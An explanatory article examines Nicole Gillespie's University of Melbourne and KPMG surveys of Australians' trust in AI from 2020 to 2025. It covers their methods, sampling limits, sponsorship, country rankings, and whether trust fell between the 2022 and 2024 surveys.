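# Australians' low trust in AI: Nicole Gillespie's survey findings, 2020 to 2025

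## How did Gillespie's surveys measure Australians' trust in AI?

In April 2025 the University of Melbourne and KPMG, an international accounting and consulting firm, published a survey of attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) in 47 countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reported that 36% of Australians were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 46% of respondents overall. The survey was the fourth in a research programme that began in 2020 with a study of Australians alone, and Australia is the only country whose results are central to all four reports.

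Nicole Gillespie, who leads the programme, studies trust in organisations and holds the Chair of Trust at the University of Melbourne's Melbourne Business School. In 2020 she was a professor of management and KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust at the University of Queensland. Steve Lockey, a research fellow who has since moved to Melbourne too, has worked on all four studies. Caitlin Curtis of the University of Queensland co-wrote the first three reports, and Tabi Ward, Alexandria Macdade and Gerard Hassed joined for the fourth. KPMG has been the industry partner throughout.

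### Four reports, three Australian samples

| Study | Fieldwork | Countries | Australian respondents | Kinds of AI asked about, besides AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 survey | 24 June to 21 July 2020 | Australia | 2,575 | Healthcare, policing, human resources, investment |
| Five-country study | Published March 2021 | Australia, US, Canada, Germany, UK | Reused from the 2020 survey | For Australians, as in 2020 |
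| 2022 survey | Late 2022, before ChatGPT's release | 17 | About 1,000 | Healthcare, public safety, human resources, recommender systems |
| 2024 survey | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | 47 | Between 1,001 and 1,098, the range for all countries | Generative AI, healthcare, human resources |

The five-country study reused Australian answers from 2020 instead of surveying Australians again, so the four reports contain three measurements of Australian opinion. This is easy to miss in the publicity. The University of Queensland's June 2021 news release, *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence*, gives as its headline result that 72% of people in the five countries do not trust AI, "with Australians leading the pack", although the Australians had answered about eleven months earlier.

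The 2022 and 2024 surveys used separate samples, so they don't track individual Australians over time. Gillespie and colleagues therefore treat differences between the two years as broad population trends.

### What counts as trust

The researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one has positive expectations of how it will operate. People can make themselves vulnerable by relying on the system's output, for instance by acting on its recommendation, or by sharing information with it. In the 2024 survey, the researchers measured trust with seven questions adapted from a scale that Gillespie published in 2012. The questions began "How willing are you to…" and covered reliance, information sharing and, most directly, trusting AI systems. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020) used eight questions about reliance and information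 sharing.

Respondents answered on a seven-point scale, which the researchers then collapsed into three groups:

| Answers on the scale | Reported as | 47 countries, 2024 | Australia, 2020, AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely unwilling, unwilling, somewhat unwilling | Unwilling to trust | 35% | 39% |
| Neither willing nor unwilling | Ambivalent | 19% | 30% |
| Somewhat willing, willing, completely willing | Willing to trust | 46% | 31% |

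People who answered "somewhat willing" are therefore counted among those willing to trust AI. The 36% of Australians in that group in 2024 combines people who were mildly willing with people who trusted AI firmly. The average score across all Australians surveyed was 3.6 on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, which is slightly on the unwilling side but some way from outright refusal.

Most of the confusion in retellings comes from the middle group, those who gave neutral answers. Gillespie and colleagues describe 54% of people across the 47 countries as "wary" of trusting AI, which includes both the ambivalent and the unwilling. The news site IT-Online reported this as more than half of people being "unwilling to trust AI", when the unwilling were 35%. The 72% in the 2021 news release also appears to combine the two groups. Among Australians in 2020, no more than 46% were unwilling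 even when asked about a specific use of AI, and the total reaches around 70% only when the neutral answers are added.

A single trust score also hides differences between people's willingness to rely on AI and their willingness to share information with it. In 2020, Australians were slightly more willing to rely on AI output (31%) than to share information with an AI system (28%). Across the 47 countries surveyed in 2024, people were more willing to share information with healthcare AI (57%) than to rely on its output (48%), and the researchers found a gap in the same direction for the other kinds of AI. They suggest that patients see sharing information as a routine part of treatment. The team's comparisons between 2022 and 2024 use only reliance, so those figures are not interchangeable with the 36%.

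The researchers distinguish trusting a system from believing that it deserves trust, which they call perceived trustworthiness. In 2024 they measured this belief with nine statements that respondents could agree or disagree with. Some concerned technical ability, such as whether most AI applications produce accurate output, and others concerned safe and ethical use. A patient might agree that a diagnostic system is accurate and still not want a doctor to act on it. Across the 47 countries, 58% of people saw AI systems as trustworthy, 12 percentage points more than were willing to trust them. Gillespie and colleagues explain the gap by the risk involved, since only relying on a system exposes a person to its errors. The two measures are still closely correlated, at 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match.

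In the 2020 survey, the researchers split trustworthiness into parts. When they asked Australians about AI in general, 56% agreed that AI systems could produce reliable and accurate output, but only 33% agreed that the systems operated with "integrity and humanity", which covered fairness, openness about data and respect for users' rights. A single question about whether AI is trustworthy would have hidden the difference between Australians' fairly good opinion of the technology's competence and their much poorer opinion of the principles behind it.

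The third measure is acceptance of AI, and the wording of the question changed over time. In 2020, Lockey and colleagues asked Australians to choose the phrase that best represented their view: 7% rejected AI, 28% tolerated it, 42% accepted it, 16% approved of it and 7% embraced it. By 2024, respondents were rating how far they accepted or approved of AI, from "not at all" to "completely". The share who accepted AI depends heavily on which of these ratings are counted. Across the 47 countries, 72% of people answered "moderately" or above, while 33% answered "highly" or "completely", which the researchers call high acceptance.

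High acceptance is a stricter measure than willingness to trust because it excludes answers in the middle of its scale, while the trust figure includes even the mildest positive answer. This difference in cut-offs could by itself explain why 46% were willing to trust AI but only 33% reported high acceptance, so the gap does not necessarily mean that many people trust AI without accepting it.

### Which AI people had in mind

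People asked about "AI" may think of different things, such as a chatbot, a medical scan or a film robot. To control for this, the researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one use case and asked about trust, acceptance, risks and benefits for that use case only. In 2024, respondents first answered questions about their understanding of AI. They then read a general definition, adapted from one by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and a description of their use case. Because assignment was random, a difference in trust between healthcare AI and hiring software should reflect the applications rather than systematic differences between the people answering.

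Trust and support varied with how AI was used. In 2020, 31% of Australians were willing to trust AI in general, and 27% were willing to trust the specific systems. Support for developing and using AI ranged from 49% for healthcare to 34% for human resources, where managers would use it to inform hiring and promotion. Healthcare again ranked highest in 2024, when 52% of people across the 47 countries were willing to trust healthcare AI, compared with 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request) and 42% for human resources AI.

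The headline figure is in effect the average of those four groups, which were about equal in size. Without healthcare, the international figure falls from 46% to about 44%. Australia's 36% likewise describes trust in a particular set of applications and would shift somewhat with a different set.

The AI applications covered by the surveys changed over time. The 2020 survey included policing and investment tools. The 2022 survey covered public safety and recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, and generative AI was first included in 2024. To compare 2022 with 2024, Gillespie and colleagues used only the three categories common to both years: AI in general, healthcare and human resources. They also recalculated scores where questions had been added or dropped. This comparison is therefore much more reliable than one between published headline figures, such as the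 31% from 2020 and the 36% from 2024, which are based on different questions about different applications.

The descriptions may have influenced respondents' answers. Those assigned to healthcare in 2024 read about a system "used to improve the diagnosis of disease", which doctors would use to inform their decisions. This describes the intended purpose fairly, but it implies that the system helps and that a doctor stays in charge. People might trust a hospital's actual software less if they hadn't read such a description.

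### Who answered

All the Australian data come from online research panels, pools of people who have signed up to take surveys. For the 2020 survey, Lockey and colleagues matched their sample to official statistics on gender, age and state. As a further check, they asked whether people had downloaded COVIDSafe, the government's contact-tracing app. In their sample 43% had, compared with 44% in an Australian National University survey of 3,249 people that May. This was a good check because installing the app meant sharing personal data with a digital system, and unusually trusting or suspicious people would probably have installed it at a different rate.

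In 2024 the survey company Dynata supplied the panels, and the researchers matched each country's sample to its adult population on age, gender and region. The Australian sample was 51% women and had a mean age of 50, with 24% aged 65 or over. The team had trouble reaching older people in eight countries, but Australia was not one of them. The researchers removed respondents who rushed or failed attention checks.

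Matching on three characteristics cannot make a panel fully representative of the country. The panel misses people who are not online and people who would never join one, and both groups may feel differently about technology from other Australians. Panel members have already agreed to give their opinions to a company over the internet. If that makes them more comfortable with digital systems than average, the surveys overstate Australians' trust, but readers cannot tell from the published figures whether it does.

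Sampling has a larger effect on comparisons between countries. The 2024 samples from emerging economies contained too many university graduates, and graduates across the survey tended to trust AI more. Part of the gap between Australia and, say, Nigeria or India could therefore be due to who answered. Gillespie and colleagues reran the comparisons with statistical controls for age and education and found the same pattern. Those controls cannot correct for other ways in which urban, internet-connected panel members differ from other people in their countries.

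Sample size also limits the surveys' precision. With about 1,000 respondents, a result of 36% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, even if the panel were a true random sample. Only about 250 Australians answered about each use case in 2024, which doubles the margin to about six points. Small differences in Australians' trust between one kind of AI and another therefore deserve little weight, as do gaps of a point or two between Australia and the countries ranked next to it.

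### KPMG's money and the question of independence

KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the 2024 survey. A research partnership between the university and KPMG Australia, attached to the Chair in Trust, provided further support.

KPMG advises companies on how to adopt and govern AI, so it has a commercial interest in what the surveys find. Companies have more reason to buy such advice if the public distrusts AI and would trust it more with better safeguards. In the University of Queensland's *Trust issues* (2021), the partners openly described their aim as combining KPMG's business expertise with the university's research to help organisations restore and strengthen trust. The 2024 report recommends, among other measures, that organisations get independent third-party assurance of their AI systems, a service that large accounting firms sell.

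Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team conducted and reported the 2024 research independently, with advice from a board of academics and industry experts. Their statement deserves some weight, but the team's leader holds a chair supported by the study's sponsor, and no outside body has confirmed the statement. The University of Queensland's ethics approval covers how researchers treat participants, not whether the research was independent of its sponsor.

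The separation between sponsor and researchers has also varied. The 2020 report lists Ali Akbari as KPMG Australia's AI capability lead and as one of the firm's advisers. Akbari is a co-author of *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023), the report on the 2022 survey, although it credits the University of Queensland team with leading the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. The 2024 report has five authors, all from the University of Melbourne's research team, and thanks Akbari among the experts who gave feedback.

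KPMG's sponsorship could more easily have influenced the surveys' choice of topics and the reports' recommendations than the 36% figure. The trust questions come from earlier academic scales, and the researchers publish sample wording and the rule for grouping answers, so it would be hard to distort the result without anyone noticing.

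## Where did Australia rank among 47 countries?

In the 2024 survey, Australia came 37th of 47 countries for willingness to trust AI and last for the belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. People who retell the findings often merge the two results. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page lists an item headlined "Australian workers lead the world in mistrust of AI", but the evidence given is that 30% of Australians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. That question was separate from the one about trust, and many of the people who answered it weren't workers.

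Ten countries ranked below Australia on trust, including Germany (32%), Japan (28%) and Finland (25%). When Gillespie and colleagues asked employees how willing they were to trust AI for work, Australians averaged 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 in Canada and 3.6 in Finland and Japan.

| Measure, 2024 | Australia | Advanced economies | All 47 countries | Australia's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
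| Willing to trust AI | 36% | 39% | 46% | 37th |
| See AI as technically able | 54% | – | 65% | 42nd for trustworthiness overall |
| See AI as safe and ethical to use | 41% | – | 52% | 42nd for trustworthiness overall |
| Accept AI at least moderately | 49% | 65% | 72% | Joint last on average score |
| Say benefits outweigh risks | 30% | 38% | 42% | 47th |
| Say risks outweigh benefits | 46% | 37% | 32% | – |
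| Expect benefits from AI | 65% | 79% | 83% | Joint 45th on average score |
| Have experienced benefits | 55% | 65% | 73% | – |
| Are concerned about negative outcomes | 78% | 79% | 79% | Near the middle |
| Have experienced negative outcomes | 37% | 40% | 43% | – |
| Feel optimistic | 45% | 61% | 68% | 47th |
| Feel worried | 62% | 64% | 61% | – |
| Feel excited | 36% | 51% | 60% | – |
| Have had AI training | 24% | 32% | 39% | Joint 37th |
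| Can use AI tools effectively | 48% | 51% | 60% | – |
| Use AI at least every few months | 50% | 58% | 66% | Joint 39th |

A dash marks a missing average or overall ranking. The International Monetary Fund classes 30 of the surveyed countries as advanced economies. The other 17, including China, India and Brazil, are emerging economies.

### Trust and acceptance

Australia tied with Sweden, Slovakia and Portugal at 36% on trust, one point ahead of Belgium, so its rank is approximate. All 17 emerging economies ranked higher, from Poland at 41% to Nigeria at 79%. Among the 30 advanced economies, Australia ranked 20th, three points below the average, which is low but not unusual.

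*The Australian Story* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 54% of Australians considered AI systems technically competent and helpful, compared with 65% of people across all countries. Fewer considered them safe and secure to use, at 41% in Australia and 52% across all countries. Australians were therefore about 11 points more sceptical on both counts, but the gap between perceived competence and perceived safety was the same 13 points.

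Australia ranked even lower on acceptance of AI than on trust. About half of Australians (49%) reported at least moderate acceptance, compared with 72% across the survey. New Zealand and Australia had the smallest shares of people reporting high acceptance, at 15 to 17%, against 33% internationally. They also shared the lowest average score, 2.5 on a five-point scale. Low trust can't fully explain this, because Finns were much less willing than Australians to trust AI but had slightly higher average acceptance, at 2.7. Lithuanians were about as distrustful as Australians but averaged 3.2.

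Press coverage has misreported some of these results. Information Age (2025), the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, put Australia lowest on acceptance, excitement and optimism "alongside New Zealand and the Netherlands". The Netherlands belongs in that group for optimism, but its average for acceptance was 3.0, well above Australia's. The article also quotes an AI strategist, Brooke Wright, as saying "no wonder 36 per cent of Aussies are sceptical", but 36% is the share who were willing to trust AI.

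### Fewer benefits, similar fears

Australians are about as worried about AI as people in other countries. In the survey, 78% were concerned about negative outcomes such as misinformation, inaccurate results and the loss of human contact, one point below the international figure. Twelve countries had a higher average level of concern. Australians were somewhat less likely than people elsewhere to have experienced or seen such outcomes (37% against 43%), although 58% reported the most common one, losing human interaction and connection.

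The large differences were in perceived benefits. Only 65% of Australians expected AI to bring a range of benefits, 18 points below the international figure, and the gap for benefits already experienced was also 18 points. Only Finland had a lower average score for expected benefits.

Australians were about as worried about AI as people in other countries, and slightly less worried than people in advanced economies generally. But they were the least optimistic of any country's respondents, and their level of excitement was 24 points below the international figure. In KPMG's *Canada lagging global peers in AI trust and literacy* (2025), 68% of Canadians were worried, more than in Australia, but 51% were also optimistic.

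Australia came last when Gillespie and colleagues asked respondents to weigh the benefits of the kind of AI assigned to them against its risks "for you personally". Among Australians, 46% said the risks were greater and about a quarter considered the two balanced. People with ordinary fears about AI but low expectations of it will tend to say the risks are greater, which helps explain Australia's ranking. The words "for you personally" also matter, because someone might think AI valuable to hospitals or businesses but see little in it for themselves.

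*The Australian Story* says that just over half of Australians have realised benefits from AI, but Gillespie and colleagues asked about benefits only if people had some experience of the kind of AI assigned to them. In advanced economies, 55% of those asked about AI in general had such experience, compared with 45% for generative AI, 15% for human resources AI and 13% for healthcare AI. If Australians were typical of these countries, roughly a third of the Australian sample, or a little over 300 people, answered the questions about benefits.

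The 55% also seems to be an average across the twelve benefits on the list, since the international figure of 73% matches such an average. Some benefits were much more common. For example, 72% of the Australians who answered had seen AI reduce the time spent on repetitive tasks. With about 300 respondents, the margin of error is between five and six points, so the 18-point gap from the international figure is too large to be sampling error. Still, the result does not mean that 55% of all Australians have benefited from AI.

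### How secure is last place?

Suppose that 1,000 randomly chosen Australians answered the question about benefits and risks, and 30% said that benefits were greater. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.028,

or nearly three percentage points. The true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 27% and 33%. New Zealand and the Netherlands, both at 31%, have margins of almost the same size.

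A comparison between two countries carries the sampling error of both. For two samples of 1,000 with results near 30%, the margin of error on the difference is about four points. Chance could easily produce the one-point difference between Australia and New Zealand. It could also produce Australia's differences from Canada, Finland and Sweden (all 32%), France and Ireland (both 33%) and, narrowly, Belgium (34%).

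The order also depends on how one summarises the answers. The 30% includes everyone who thought the benefits outweighed the risks, even "slightly", and doesn't reflect how strongly people held the opposite view. When Gillespie and colleagues averaged all the answers on the seven-point scale, the Netherlands came last with 3.5, and Australia shared the next-lowest score, 3.6, with Canada and Sweden.

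It is therefore safer to place Australia among about nine countries at the bottom than to call Australians the most negative people in the survey. The 12-point gap between Australia and the international figure far exceeds the margin of error. The gaps with the UK (seven points) and the US (five points) also exceed it, though the US gap only just does. These margins account for chance, but not for the limits of online panels.

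### Training, knowledge and use

The survey's AI literacy measures combine training with people's ratings of their own knowledge and ability. Only 24% of Australians had received any AI training or education, whether at university, at work or elsewhere. Six other countries had the same figure, and only the Czech Republic, Japan, Germany and Hungary had lower ones. Gillespie and colleagues' chart puts Australia 43rd, last of the seven tied countries, because it lists them in reverse alphabetical order, starting with Sweden.

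Over 60% of Australians rated their knowledge of AI as low, compared with 48% of all respondents. Among Australians, 48% thought they could use AI tools effectively, close to the 51% average for advanced economies.

Low ratings may partly reflect modesty. Gillespie and colleagues also asked respondents whether social media, virtual assistants and facial recognition use AI. On average, 33% of Australians were unaware that they do, slightly fewer than the 36% across all countries. (The appendix with the country results labels this column "awareness", but the numbers fit the other findings only if they count people who were unaware.) Three yes-or-no questions are a crude test of knowledge, but Australians' results don't suggest that they know less about AI than people in other countries.

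Australia ranked lowest for interest in learning more about AI, though the published figures disagree. The main international report gives 59% of Australians as interested, against 83% overall, while *The Australian Story* gives 49%. The higher figure is probably right, because the main report also states that 41% of Australians had little or no interest, which leaves 59%, and that a group of seven low-scoring countries ranged from 59% to 67%. Finland also had 41% with little or no interest, so Australia appears to share last place.

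Australians' use of AI was less unusual than their opinion of it. Half used AI regularly, meaning at least once every few months for personal purposes, work or study. The figure was the same in Canada, Hungary, Japan and New Zealand, and lowest in the Netherlands, at 43%.

The country rankings give only mixed support to the idea that low training explains low trust. Benjie Thomas, the head of KPMG in Canada, makes this argument about Canadians, saying that low literacy is holding them back from trusting AI. Only 19% of Hungarians had training, the lowest share in any country, yet 54% were willing to trust AI. In Finland, 31% had training, more than in Australia, but trust was the lowest in the survey.

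### What Australia shares with similar countries

| 2024 | Australia | New Zealand | Canada | UK | US | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 36% | 34% | 34% | 42% | 41% | 57% |
| Say benefits outweigh risks | 30% | 31% | 32% | 37% | 35% | 50% |
| Use AI at least every few months | 50% | 50% | 50% | 52% | 53% | 80% |
| Have had AI training | 24% | 24% | 24% | 27% | 28% | 50% |

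Much of Australia's low standing on trust comes from being a rich country. Australians were ten points below the international figure, but only three points below the average for advanced economies. Wealth accounts for less of the gap on other measures. On whether benefits outweigh risks, Australia was 12 points below the international figure and eight points below other advanced economies. On acceptance, it was 23 points below the international figure and 16 points below other advanced economies.

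Australia is closer to other rich English-speaking countries. The other four in the table average about 38% for trust and 34% for benefits outweighing risks, two and four points above Australia. New Zealand's results are nearly the same as Australia's. Gillespie and colleagues found that 48% of New Zealanders accepted AI, 66% expected benefits, 54% of those asked had experienced them and 76% were concerned about negative outcomes, all within two points of the Australian figures.

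Gillespie and colleagues also found that people in seven advanced economies were markedly less interested in learning about AI and less likely to expect benefits from it. These were the five English-speaking countries in the table, plus Japan and Finland. An explanation that applied only to Australia, such as a government policy or a local scandal, would not easily account for this pattern. The five English-speaking countries did differ in trust, which was above the advanced-economy average in the UK and the US but below it in Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

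Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, suggest that people in emerging economies may trust AI more because it offers them greater relative benefits and opportunities. Where doctors are scarce, for example, a diagnostic system could give people care they would otherwise go without. Australians have better access to such services, so they have less to gain. This fits the finding that Australians differ from others mainly in the benefits they see, but it can't be the whole explanation. Norway is at least as rich as Australia, yet 54% of Norwegians were willing to trust AI. In Singapore, 47% thought benefits outweighed risks, compared with 30% in Australia.

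### Australians at work

Employees answered the workplace questions, and only those who use AI in their jobs answered the ones about misuse. In Australia, 65% of employees said their organisation used AI, and 49% used it regularly themselves. That 49% equals the average for advanced economies and is below the 58% across all countries.

Australian employees reported gains from AI, though again less often than those elsewhere. Among those in organisations using AI, 48% to 63% said it had improved efficiency, work quality, access to accurate information or innovation, depending on the outcome. The range across all countries was 58% to 67%.

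Among Australians who used AI at work, 57% had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 59% had made mistakes because of it. The international figures were 66% and 56%, so Australians were less likely to skip checking but about as likely to make mistakes. These percentages include people who did these things only rarely. Such people made up 24 of the 66 percentage points for relying on unchecked output internationally.

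New Zealanders had similar attitudes but reported less trouble with AI at work. Among them, 46% had made mistakes because of AI, and 34% had used it in ways that broke policies or guidelines. The Australian figure for breaking policies is higher. Gillespie and colleagues give it as 44% in their two-page Australian snapshot and 48% in *The Australian Story*. The larger number may combine several questions, since *The Australian Story* counts uploading sensitive company information to public AI tools among the breaches.

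Generative AI was the type of AI Australian employees used most, but only 30% said their organisation had a policy on its use, compared with 41% internationally. Across all countries, however, AI users whose employers had such a policy were more likely to report breaking rules or uploading sensitive material (56%) than those whose employers had none (33%), perhaps because people are more likely to notice a breach when there are rules.

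## Did Australians' trust in AI fall between 2020 and 2025?

Australians' trust in AI fell between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, although the published headline figures suggest a slight rise. In 2020, 31% of Australians were willing to trust AI in general and 27% were willing to trust specific applications. The headline figure was 34% in 2022 and 36% in 2024. But Gillespie and colleagues also compared answers to questions that the 2022 and 2024 surveys both asked about the same uses of AI, and found that Australians had become less willing to rely on it and less convinced that it was trustworthy. No equally reliable comparison goes back to 2020, so the evidence for a fall covers only 2022 to 2024.

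### Opinion before ChatGPT

Australians were lukewarm about AI in 2020 but rarely hostile. Most accepted or tolerated it. Lockey and colleagues found that 57% supported the development and use of AI in general, and their chart shows that 17% opposed it. Their text gives the share opposed as 28%, but that is the figure for specific applications.

Only 51% of respondents had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year, and 61% reported a low understanding of it. Among social media users, 59% did not know that the apps use AI. Trust was higher among people under 40 (36%) than among those aged 40 to 55 (24%) or over 55 (23%).

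Most Australians were at least moderately comfortable with AI at work when it was used to protect an organisation's security (79%) or automate tasks. But between 46% and 57% reported low comfort with its use in choosing recruits, evaluating performance or monitoring staff. A majority (59%) disagreed that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated.

The five-country study had ranked Australians as the most distrustful of AI. In the 2022 survey, which had new respondents and covered 17 countries, 34% of Australians were willing to trust AI, more than Canadians (32%), the French (31%), Estonians (26%) or Finns (16%). Australians stood out more for their low view of AI's benefits. Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of them expected a range of benefits, but that they rated those benefits lower than people in any other country surveyed. Only the Japanese were less interested in learning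 about AI. Both attitudes persisted in 2024, but Australians' low expectations of AI predate ChatGPT and so can't be a reaction to it.

Australians' views of AI in the workplace had changed little by 2022. About 40% were willing to trust AI at work, and 53% disagreed that it would create more jobs than it destroyed.

### The questions that stayed the same

The table gives the average scores that Gillespie and colleagues published for the three uses of AI that both surveys covered. The 17-country averages include Australia.

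| Measure | Scale | Australia, 2022 | Australia, 2024 | 17 countries, 2022 | 17 countries, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on AI | 1–7 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | 1–7 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Benefits against risks (higher means more benefit) | 1–7 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Perceived adequacy of safeguards | 1–7 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Perceived risks | 1–5 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
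| Worry | 1–5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Trust in AI at work (employees) | 1–7 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Self-rated knowledge | 1–5 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

A fall of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale is equivalent to four people in ten each choosing an answer one step lower. It moved Australians' average willingness to rely on AI from just below neutral to halfway between neutral and "somewhat unwilling". Australians also went from seeing the benefits and risks as evenly balanced to thinking the risks slightly greater.

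Changes of this size are unlikely to be chance. If the surveys divided respondents evenly among the uses of AI, about 600 Australians answered about the three shared uses in 2022 and about 750 in 2024. Individual answers on a seven-point scale typically have a standard deviation of around 1.5 points. On that assumption, the 95% margin of error for a change between the two years is

1.96 × 1.5 × √(1/600 + 1/750) ≈ 0.16.

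The researchers use a stricter test, which counts a change only if chance would produce one that large less than once in a thousand times. This raises the threshold to about 0.27 points. The three falls of 0.4 are well above it. The fall of 0.3 in the perceived adequacy of safeguards may not reach it, because the published averages are rounded and the true change could be as small as 0.2. The changes of 0.1 in knowledge and in trust at work are too small to interpret.

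Reliance fell slightly more in Australia than on average, but it fell further in Japan, Brazil and Germany, and by the same amount in five countries, including Canada and the UK. Only Israel's average for perceived trustworthiness fell further than Australia's. Australia was already 0.4 points below the 17-country average for reliance in 2022, so most of the 0.5-point gap in 2024 existed before the decline.

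Worry about AI, however, rose less in Australia than in the other countries, because Australians were already among the most worried in 2022, when only the French had a higher average. By 2024 the other countries had largely caught up.

Australians became more doubtful that laws and regulations were enough to make AI safe. Gillespie and colleagues report no overall change across the 17 countries, because the international average stayed at 4.0. But the average fell in ten of the countries and rose in only five, and South Korea's increase, from 3.4 to 4.0, offset several of the falls. The ten included Canada, Germany, the UK and the US, so Australians' growing doubt was common among rich Western countries.

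### Why the headline figure rose anyway

The headline trust figure covers more than people's willingness to rely on AI, and the applications it is based on changed between the two surveys. The figure could therefore stay level or rise even if Australians became less willing to rely on AI for diagnosis or hiring.

Results from other countries show how large the effect can be. In Estonia, the published share willing to trust AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2024, yet Estonians' average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.1 to 4.0 on the comparable questions. In Brazil, the published share fell only from 56% to 55%, while the share willing to rely on AI fell from 67% to 53%. Australia's two-point rise is also smaller than the sampling error, which is about four points for a difference between two samples of 1,000.

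Australians' average willingness to rely on AI was 3.7 in 2020, then 3.9 and 3.5 in the later surveys. But the 2020 survey covered different applications, including policing and investment, so it is unclear whether trust rose before it fell or the change in applications produced the initial increase.

### Other comparisons that mislead

Someone who lines up the published percentages will find several apparent trends:

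| Published figure for Australia | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept AI | 65% | 55% | 49% |
| Say benefits outweigh risks | 43% (AI in general), 32% (specific uses) | 44% | 30% |
| Want AI regulated | 96% | 70% | 77% |
| Find current safeguards sufficient | 25–32%, depending on the statement | 35% | 30% |
| Are concerned about risks | – | 81% | 78% |
| Are interested in learning more | 86% | 65% | 59% |

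Support for regulation did not collapse after 2020, but later surveys used a stricter measure of it. In 2020, Lockey and colleagues asked Australians who should regulate AI and let them tick as many answers as they liked. Only 4% ticked the option that regulation is not needed, and the researchers counted the other 96% as expecting regulation. That group included anyone who had no strong view but ticked "industry". The later surveys reported how many people thought regulation was necessary. Gillespie and colleagues found that 77% of Australians thought so in 2024, up from 70% in 2022.

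The drop from 43% to 30% in people who think benefits outweigh risks is almost as unreliable. The 43% comes from Australians asked about AI in general, whereas the 30% also includes those asked about generative AI, healthcare and hiring. Opinion varied a great deal between uses in 2020, when 42% thought the benefits of healthcare AI outweighed its risks and 42% thought the risks of AI in human resources outweighed its benefits. Compared with the 2020 figure across the specific uses, which was 32%, the 2024 figure looks almost unchanged. The wording also changed, as the 2024 question asked about benefits and risks "for you personally". The fall from 4.0 to 3.6 on the comparable questions is much better evidence that opinion has worsened since 2022.

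Acceptance is harder to judge. The 65% for 2020 combines everyone who chose "accept", "approve" or "embrace" from a list of phrases, so it is on a different scale from the 49% for 2024. Acceptance fell six points between 2022 and 2024, which is more than sampling error and matches the fall in reliance. But the set of applications also changed, which could explain part of the drop, and Gillespie and colleagues did not recalculate acceptance for their comparison.

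Australians' scores for concern about AI's risks rose from 3.2 to 3.5, although the reported percentage fell from 81% to 78%. The 81% is probably wrong. Gillespie and colleagues report that Australians' greatest concern in 2022 was cybersecurity, at 84%, followed by job losses at 78%. The overall figure is an average over a long list of risks, so it can't reach 81% if all but one of them scored 78% or less. Canada had the same score of 3.2 and nearly the same top two concerns, but its overall figure was 71%. The Australian figure may be a misprint for 71%, in which case the percentage rose too.

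Interest in learning about AI shows the most striking decline, from 86% to 59%. Part of this may come from differences in how the surveys asked the question or grouped the answers, particularly after 2020. Self-rated understanding hardly changed. In 2020, 61% of Australians reported low understanding, compared with 59% in 2022 and over 60% in 2024. Results on a small factual test were also stable. On average, 34% of Australians in 2022 were unaware that common technologies such as facial recognition use AI, compared with 33% in 2024.

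### More use, less trust

While trust was falling, AI spread quickly through Australian workplaces. The share of Australian employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 23% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. Across the 17 countries, the share rose from 34% to 71%, so Australia went from 11 percentage points behind to 6.

The true increase may be smaller. In 2022 employees could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". In 2024 they rated the extent of their organisation's use on a five-point scale, and Gillespie and colleagues counted even limited use as adoption. An employee who knew of one minor AI tool might have answered "no" or "don't know" the first time and "to a small extent" the second. Employees' own use of AI also rose, however, from 36% to 59% in Australia and from 54% to 67% across the 17 countries. (The 59% is higher than the 49% who used AI regularly at work in 2024, presumably because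 it includes occasional users.)

The 2020 survey can't be used to extend this trend back. In 2020, about two-thirds of Australians said that at least some of their work involved AI, far more than the 36% of employees who reported using it two years later. Work can "involve" AI that people never deliberately use, such as an email filter.

Gillespie and colleagues think the growth in use helps explain the fall in trust. As people gained experience with AI, especially general-purpose generative tools, they became more aware of its weaknesses as well as its abilities. They may, for instance, have seen a chatbot "hallucinate", or state something false as fact. The researchers suggest that people then relied on AI more selectively, and that a more realistic view may be replacing the hype. On this reading, some loss of trust is healthy, because people should rely less on a tool they know makes mistakes.

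It is plausible that people came to trust AI less after they started using it, but the surveys can't test this because each used a separate sample. More Australians used AI in 2024, and Australians on average trusted it less, but the new users may not be the people whose trust fell. Perhaps they became more trusting while news reports about deepfakes and job losses put off people who had never used a chatbot.

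Differences between countries give little support to the explanation that exposure to AI was the main cause of the fall. The correlation between the growth in employees' use of AI and the fall in willingness to rely on it, calculated from the published country figures, is almost exactly zero. Japan had the largest fall in willingness to rely on AI, from 4.0 to 3.3, although its employees' use rose by only two percentage points. In South Korea, use rose by 16 points and willingness stayed at 4.1. This is a rough check because it covers only 17 countries, uses rounded scores and leaves out AI use at home, but one would expect at least some correlation if exposure were the main cause.

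Two of the Australian results also fit poorly with the explanation that experience taught people what AI can't do. Use of AI at work grew quickly, but employees' trust in AI at work barely changed. And Australians felt no better informed about AI in 2024 than in 2022. The second result doesn't rule out the explanation, because discovering that a chatbot makes things up could leave people less sure of their knowledge.

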